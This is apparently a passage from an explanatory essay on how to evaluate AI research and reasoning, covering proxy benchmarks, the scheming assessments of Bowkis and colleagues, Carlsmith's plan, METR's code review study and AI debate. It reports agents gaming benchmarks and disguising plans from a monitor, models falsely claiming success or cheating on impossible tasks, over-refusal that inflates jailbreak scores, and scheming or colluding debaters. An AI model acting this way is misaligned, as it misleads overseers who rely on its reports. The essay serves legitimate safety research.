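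A failure is therefore stronger evidence against an idea when the executor is more skilled. Suppose 30 of 100 ideas are good, and an executor gets 60% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones to work. Good ideas account for 18 of the 25 apparent successes and 12 of the 75 failures, so discarding everything that failed would lose 40% of the good ideas. An executor who could get 90% of the good ideas to work would lose only three of them.

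Users often repair errors without telling anyone. A programmer who follows a plan with a missing step will probably supply the step and report that the plan worked. To guard against this, Si and colleagues had their researchers list every change they made. The researchers made about three changes per project, mostly to data, sample sizes and other experimental details, and reviewers rated the human and AI projects as about equally faithful to the original ideas. Six AI ideas had called for people to rate a model's outputs, but the researchers used automatic ratings instead to save time and money. Leaving those six out didn't change the conclusions.

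Automated users can change an idea too. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) put 40 ideas through an automated research program that refined each one before and during the experiments. The refinement pulled ideas on other subjects towards interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, so the results were partly about ideas that the program had substituted. Chen and colleagues limited this by having each agent describe its method before training, freezing the description, and having a monitoring model compare it with the code.

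### How far proxy gains held up

Evaluators usually can't measure the result they care about, so they measure a proxy instead. For example, Chen and colleagues wanted models that behave better in real use, but the scores they gave their agents came from public benchmarks. They report that the agents' best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

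These gains carried over to other tests fairly well. On all ten behaviours, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. It also nearly always did better in audits, where another model invented scenarios to provoke the bad behaviour. Methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the audits are proxies as well, since a model acted as both auditor and judge. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

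Using several benchmarks at once seems to have been essential. When agents tried to improve results on a single benchmark for resisting hidden instructions, the winner closed 70.9% of the gap there. On two related benchmarks it hadn't seen, it closed one gap by 2.0% and widened the other by 11.9%. The researchers repeated this on a larger scale with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safety training. Each of three eight-agent teams improved results on its assigned benchmark, but almost none of the gain carried over to the others.

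Even with several benchmarks, gains at the top of the ranking meant little. For two behaviours, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different points in the ranking. Audit scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer:

| Method's position on the benchmarks | Audit score, deception | Audit score, hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom 1% | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Bottom 10% | 7.0 | 5.6 |
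| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods at the top of the ranking did almost no better in the audits than those in the middle. On deception, the lowest-ranked method had a slightly positive benchmark score but made the model worse than no training did. With only four methods per behaviour, the exact shape of the relationship is uncertain, but an evaluator would be unwise to treat a small gain in a proxy as progress.

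Some methods improved the proxy while making something else worse. A model can score well on jailbreak benchmarks by refusing everything. On two of these benchmarks, the methods that Chen and colleagues rejected for excessive refusal closed two to three times as much of the gap as the methods they accepted. They also rejected methods that clearly harmed general ability, but that check only detected drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following fell in all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop could be chance, but if rises and falls were equally likely and independent, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand times.

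Agents sometimes broke the rules deliberately. A monitoring model found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, a low rate that excludes any cheating it missed. None of the methods reported as best came from those 39 attempts. In two thirds of the cases, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. In other cases, agents imitated a benchmark's format in the training data or hid a forbidden plan from the reviewer by disguising it.

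Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model reached an alignment score of 65% in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model. Here Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the audit score, so the audit was not the independent test it had been in the main experiments.

### Where the cost goes

Using reasoning can cost far more than reading it. Si and colleagues paid their researchers $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and reviewers $50 per review, for a total of about $2,870 per idea before computing costs. At the $800 a day assumed earlier for First Proof's referees, the 103 hours alone would cost about $10,300. Reviewers then spent nearly an hour on each review of the results, so in this case downstream evaluation added both the cost of carrying out the proposal and a second round of reading.

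The two groups in the worked test need 1,536 attempts in total at 20 minutes each, or 512 hours. At $100 an hour, that costs $51,200, while an expert could rate the argument in ten minutes for about $17. The test might be worth it if thousands of referees would follow the advice, but not for an argument that only a few people will read. Running the test on models instead of students would be much cheaper, but it would only show whether the argument helps those models.

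Downstream evaluation lowers the cost when one test can score many ideas. Suppose a lab spends $20,000 building and validating a set of benchmarks, and each automated trial costs $5. If an expert review costs $400, the benchmarks are cheaper once there are at least 51 ideas to score. For 1,601 ideas, they would cost about $28,000 and the reviews about $640,000. However, someone still has to check the benchmarks themselves, to make sure that a high score means what the lab thinks it means. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 questions and 25 model responses by hand for each benchmark before using it, and still needed the unseen benchmarks, audits and monitors.

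Sometimes other people have already done the work that a test requires. Ranard's test takes little extra work because physicists had written the papers for their own purposes. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, AI agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the output. They inspected the output rather than using it, but they could compare it with what they had learned from doing the research themselves.

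Testing reasoning by using it can also harm people who never agreed to the test. If a company releases a chatbot's financial advice to find out whether it works, it saves on expert review, but its customers lose money when the advice is wrong. Where failure would be unacceptable, somebody has to check the reasoning before anyone uses it. Even when failures are harmless, the results may come too late to be useful. A lab can't use a forecast about next year to decide today whether to trust the model that made it, and by the time the outcome is known, the lab will probably be using a different model.

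## Whether checkable work can vouch for uncheckable work

If nobody can check a piece of reasoning, and testing it in use would take too long or do too much harm, an evaluator can look at how well the model does on work that people can check. Patients judge doctors this way. Most cannot assess a diagnosis, but they know that the doctor passed difficult exams and that earlier patients recovered.

AI safety research is a hard case for this approach because it mixes checkable and uncheckable work. Anyone with the code can rerun an experiment, but there is no accepted method for deciding whether a set of experiments shows that a new model is safe to release. Developers also want models to do more of this research, including research on making their successors safe.

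### How honest agents could still mislead

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people assess the next. The assessment ends in an estimate of how likely the new model is to be scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is low enough, the developer releases the model and uses it to help assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research aren't scheming, and argue that these agents could still produce a convincing assessment that is catastrophically wrong.

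The argument starts from the premise that safety assessments need fuzzy judgements. Researchers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm, so they use stand-ins, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how much the results reveal about the powerful model. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 included an argument about the catastrophic risk from its models automating research. Although the conclusion may be true, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument and found the conclusion inadequately supported, partly because the argument relied on a survey of staff.

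One objection is that other industries manage with judgements like these. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has since joined Anthropic, notes that safety assessments for nuclear power and aircraft also combine many kinds of evidence. He adds that safety needn't depend entirely on a model's motives, because a developer can restrict what the model is able to do and test some of those restrictions by having models try to get around them.

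The next premise is that human judgement of these questions is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues accept that physicists gave up their mistaken belief in the aether, but credit this to experiments that forced them to change their minds. They think psychologists have corrected their mistakes less well because their hypotheses are harder to test. Against this, Carlsmith points out that the immediate aim is only to produce research as good as that of the best human experts. If people couldn't recognise good safety research, human researchers couldn't solve the problem either.

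He also sees a limit to that reply. People judge a colleague's work partly by what they know of the colleague, who is usually trying to get things right. Similarly, a detective may believe a long and consistent alibi because few suspects could invent one, but the same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence.

Bowkis and colleagues then give five reasons why errors in AI research would be harder to spot than errors in human research. The last column adds a possible answer to each:

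| Reason | How it hides errors | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation pressure | Training on human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they miss | Train on real results where they exist |
| Alien mistakes | Agents make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for | Some will look odd enough to catch |
| Correlated research | Agents with the same weights and training data make the same mistakes | Use models from several developers |
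| Volume | Reviewers have less time per paper, and more papers can depend on one another | Have models help with the reading |
| Arguments people can't follow | Reviewers can't find the errors at all | Reject such arguments unless they come with a formal proof |

Their example of an alien mistake is an agent naming a file "scheming_test.py". The name could reveal the test's purpose to the model under test, and a human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake.

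Better models can also make errors easier to find. OpenAI writes that flaws in coding benchmarks are easier to detect now than even a short time ago, and GPT-6 Astra found mistakes in physicists' own solutions. But people could confirm those errors by running the code or redoing the calculation. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures for impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Evaluators could recognise those false reports because they knew the tasks were impossible, but they rarely know anything comparable about a research conclusion.

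The final premise is that trial and error is unsafe. A developer can repeat a training run spoiled by a mistake, but if a mistake leads to the release of a dangerous model, the harm may be irreversible. This is less worrying if capabilities rise in small steps, since developers might discover through minor incidents that they had wrongly assessed a slightly stronger model. However, that works only if weaker models fail in similar ways to stronger ones. Bowkis and colleagues worry that a model might suddenly gain an ability that defeats many safety tests at once, such as manipulating its own training.

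All four premises could hold without leading to false confidence. Researchers who know that AI-written papers contain hidden errors will give each paper less weight, so the main harm might be a great deal of wasted research. But giving each paper less weight doesn't help much if all the papers are wrong for the same reason.

### Ten papers with one flaw

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming but all assume the same theory of why models behave as they do. Suppose the chance of scheming was 20% before the papers. Each paper reports a test that a harmless model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time. The new model passes all ten.

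If the tests are independent, a scheming model would pass all ten with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The chance that the model is scheming is then

0.2 × 0.5¹⁰ / (0.2 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.8) ≈ 0.02%.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model passes every test. If the theory is right, a scheming model passes each test with probability 0.444. Each paper taken alone is then as informative as before, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.444 ≈ 0.5. The chance that a scheming model passes all ten tests is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.444¹⁰, or about 0.1. After ten passes, the chance that the model is scheming is about 2.4%, 100 times higher than in the previous calculation.

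| Papers | Chance of scheming if independent | Chance of scheming with the possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.4% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 2.4% |

The ten papers provide only slightly more evidence than three independent ones, and the next 90 add almost nothing. Even if the chance that the theory is wrong were 1%, the chance of scheming after ten papers would be 0.27%, or 11 times the figure for independent papers. A lab in this position should focus its experts' time on the theory. Reducing the chance that the theory is wrong from 10% to 5% would halve the remaining risk, which no number of further papers could do.

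Each of the ten papers could be free of mistakes, reporting its test accurately and stating its assumption openly, so an expert who reviewed them one at a time would pass them all. Investors made a similar error with mortgage securities before 2008. They used data from years when house prices had mostly risen to estimate how often loans would fail together. When prices fell across the country, many loans failed at once.

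Some shared assumptions are easy to find, such as when two papers use the same technique. Others don't show up even when a reviewer compares the papers in pairs. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, any two of the first result, the second result and whether they match are independent, but any two determine the third. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing from safety engineering, where engineers draw networks showing which pieces of evidence depend on which. They also consider having an agent pick a few key papers for people to read, but then people would have to trust the agent's choice.

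### Carlsmith's plan

Carlsmith is more hopeful. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. They judge some work by whether a single number improves, such as a score for how well a model predicts text. Questions in biology and physics are less clear-cut, but researchers can keep correcting their answers with experiments and mathematics. In what he calls conceptual research, people can evaluate answers only by thinking and arguing about them. His examples are philosophy, some political debate and predictions about the far future, which have right answers that nobody can check in time.

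An idea can take great conceptual skill to produce and still fall outside this last category. Einstein's theory of relativity falls outside it because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

In Carlsmith's view, a lot of safety research resembles biology or physics. For example, researchers trained models to write insecure code and found that they then misbehaved in other ways, which other labs can test for themselves. He proposes automating this kind of research first, then using it to develop better ways of evaluating the conceptual kind. Automated researchers could run many experiments like these:

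- Keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reach the same results with its help.
- Plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether help from AI lets those people find them.
- Train a model only on text from before a certain date and have it forecast what happened next.
- Train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones that people can still mark, as evidence of how it will do on problems that nobody can mark.

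The weak point is the last step, from the hardest problems people can mark to those they can't. In the experiment on competition mathematics described earlier, a straight line through GPT-4o-mini's results at levels 2 and 3 predicts 65% at level 5, but the model solved 48% of the problems. The evaluators could see the shortfall because they had an answer key for level 5, but for a conceptual question they would have no key to check the prediction against.

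Like Carlsmith, Bowkis and colleagues recommend experiments with finished research that a model hasn't seen, and with tasks that experts can check but other people can't. Carlsmith accepts that problems with evaluation could plausibly make the whole effort fail. They differ mainly on how reassuring such experiments are. Bowkis and colleagues stress that nobody can directly measure whether a skill has carried over to a task they can't evaluate, and that safety assessments may have to be right the first time. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build AI researchers as good as the top human experts without major conceptual advances. These AI researchers could then work on the remaining conceptual problems.

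### Checking that nothing is missing

Carlsmith's plan also has to deal with omissions. If a model says a safety assessment missed a danger, people can usually investigate that danger, but they can't confirm a claim that the assessment missed nothing. Rewarding a model for every useful point it raises doesn't show how many it left out.

Carlsmith replies that, as long as the model isn't deliberately withholding ideas, the same difficulty arises throughout AI development. For example, a developer who asks a model for a new design that makes training more efficient can test the design but can't verify that it is the model's best. Carlsmith sees no clear reason why safety research should be very different.

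This is a good answer for research that searches for ideas, where missing one only slows progress. It is weaker for a safety assessment, which may reach the wrong conclusion if it misses a way for the model to cause disaster.

Evaluators can at least estimate how much they are missing, with a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 omissions in an assessment and another, working separately, finds 15, with 10 appearing on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's omissions, which suggests that the second list contains about half of all omissions, so the total would be about 30. The two lists contain 25 different omissions, so about five remain undetected.

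The estimate depends on the reviewers being independent. If all 15 omissions the second reviewer found were already on the first reviewer's list, the same calculation would put the total at 20, with none left to find. Two copies of one model could easily produce that result because they overlook the same things.

### What carries over so far

Software provides some of the clearest evidence on whether success at checkable work carries over to uncheckable work, because automatic tests and people can both evaluate the same code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares test results with human judgements. Four maintainers of three well-known software projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models from 2024 and 2025, nearly all of which had passed the benchmark's automatic tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each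 change.

The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed, even after METR adjusted for how strict they were. For the adjustment, METR had them review human-written changes already accepted by the projects, and they approved only 68%. A model whose changes they approved 34% of the time therefore got an adjusted score of 50%. On average, adjusted approval was about 24 percentage points below the automatic score. It also rose about 10 points a year more slowly from older to newer models, but METR considers the evidence for this slower rise weak because the difference shrinks if it counts only models that led the field at release.

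Some rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on about the same number of changes (61 and 60), but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. Two models with similar scores on checkable work can therefore differ a good deal on uncheckable work.

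The models had one attempt each and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable changes, and thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems. The models are also old now. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an earlier, smaller comparison in which its own staff reviewed the changes and also looked for missing documentation and missing tests of the new code.

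There is a similar gap in research between having ideas and judging them. A reference page titled *METR* summarises METR's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine learning project, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. An experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to think of those insights, test them and put them to use. But the model was poor at judging its own ideas, did too little to test its hypotheses, and drew overconfident conclusions. Poor judgement matters more on conceptual questions, where judging the idea is the whole task, than in a lab, where running the experiment can catch a bad idea.

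The evidence from conceptual questions is mixed too. In 2025, extended thinking barely improved how well models rated arguments, and scores on *MOREBENCH*'s moral dilemmas were almost unrelated to scores in mathematics and coding. But scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index have risen steadily, so models are getting better at some of this work.

Training on checkable tasks may not have caused that rise. Bowkis and colleagues make this point about writing, which models do well even though it has no answer key. People can tell good writing from bad, so developers can train models directly on people's ratings, and skill doesn't have to carry over from mathematics. The same could be true of rating philosophical arguments. To tell the two explanations apart, a developer could give one copy of a model extra training on mathematics and code alone, then compare its ratings of arguments with those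 of a copy without the extra training.

Most published measurements cover checkable work. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that METR's best-known benchmark, like most others, uses well-defined, self-contained tasks that are easy to verify, and that Claude Opus 4.6 could already solve some of the hardest. A model could solve all such tasks long before anyone knew how good its judgement was.

### Debate and decomposition

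Evaluators can try to make hard questions easier to check instead of hoping that skill carries over from checkable work. One way is decomposition, which splits a question into smaller ones that people can answer. If an argument has 100 steps and an expert needs ten minutes to check each one, checking them all takes almost 17 hours. Splitting up the argument lets several experts share the work, but it doesn't reduce the total.

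Debate can reduce the time an expert spends checking an argument. One model defends the argument, and another attacks it by naming a step it considers false. The expert checks only that step, which takes ten minutes, and the verdict decides the debate. If the step is too complicated to judge, the defender splits it into smaller steps and the attacker picks one of those. Training rewards the winner, which encourages the attacker to find real flaws and the defender to avoid them.

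In a forum discussion, Marie_DB, a co-author of Bowkis and colleagues' paper, gives two reasons why this should help. First, people can often recognise a flaw that they wouldn't have found themselves, and they have to judge only one small claim instead of the whole dispute. Second, a debater can lose because of a single inconsistency, so it can't hide a bad claim among many good ones. She is unsure whether debaters will learn to be honest, and she worries that they might cooperate to deceive the judge, for example if the attacker deliberately ignores a flaw.

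Debate has worked in tests with known answers. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two models argue for different answers to a question about a story that the judge couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. But the debaters could quote from the story, and conceptual questions have no such text.

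In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a way debate can fail, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater presents a long argument for a false conclusion. The honest debater knows one of the steps must be wrong but can't tell which.

For example, a standard test can quickly show that a 600-digit number isn't prime without finding any of its factors. Suppose a debater claims that the number is prime because it has no factor in the first range of candidates, none in the second, and so on through 100 ranges that cover every possibility. At least one of those claims is false. But the opponent would have to find a factor to pick a range that contains one, and then the right part of that range at each later stage, which could take far longer than the test.

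If one step in 100 is false and the opponent has to guess, it picks the false step once in 100 attempts. In the other 99 debates, the expert checks a sound step and the false conclusion wins. The expert can't solve this by siding with anyone who insists there must be an error somewhere, because a debater can say that about any long argument, including a sound one. The quick test would settle the matter in the prime number example, but most arguments have no such test.

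In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose a partial solution. The opponent gives each step a probability of being true, instead of having to name the false step, and the first debater chooses which of those estimates to dispute. They prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win without needing much more computing power than a dishonest one. The main assumption is that the argument is stable, meaning that tiny changes in the probabilities of the steps don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. A chain of 100 independent steps that all have to be true is not stable, because lowering the probability of each step from 100% to 99% lowers the probability of the conclusion from 100% to about 37%.

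According to Bowkis and colleagues, splitting a safety assessment into smaller questions raises two further difficulties. Some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy, such as how relevant an experiment on a weaker model is to the new one. Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in safety research.

The other difficulty is combining the answers. Debate works most naturally for arguments in which the conclusion follows if every step is true. A safety assessment combines many uncertain pieces of evidence, and existing methods don't handle the connections between them well. In the earlier example, ten debates could correctly establish that each paper reported its test accurately. The chance that the model was scheming would still be 2.4%, because none of the debates was about the theory that the papers shared.
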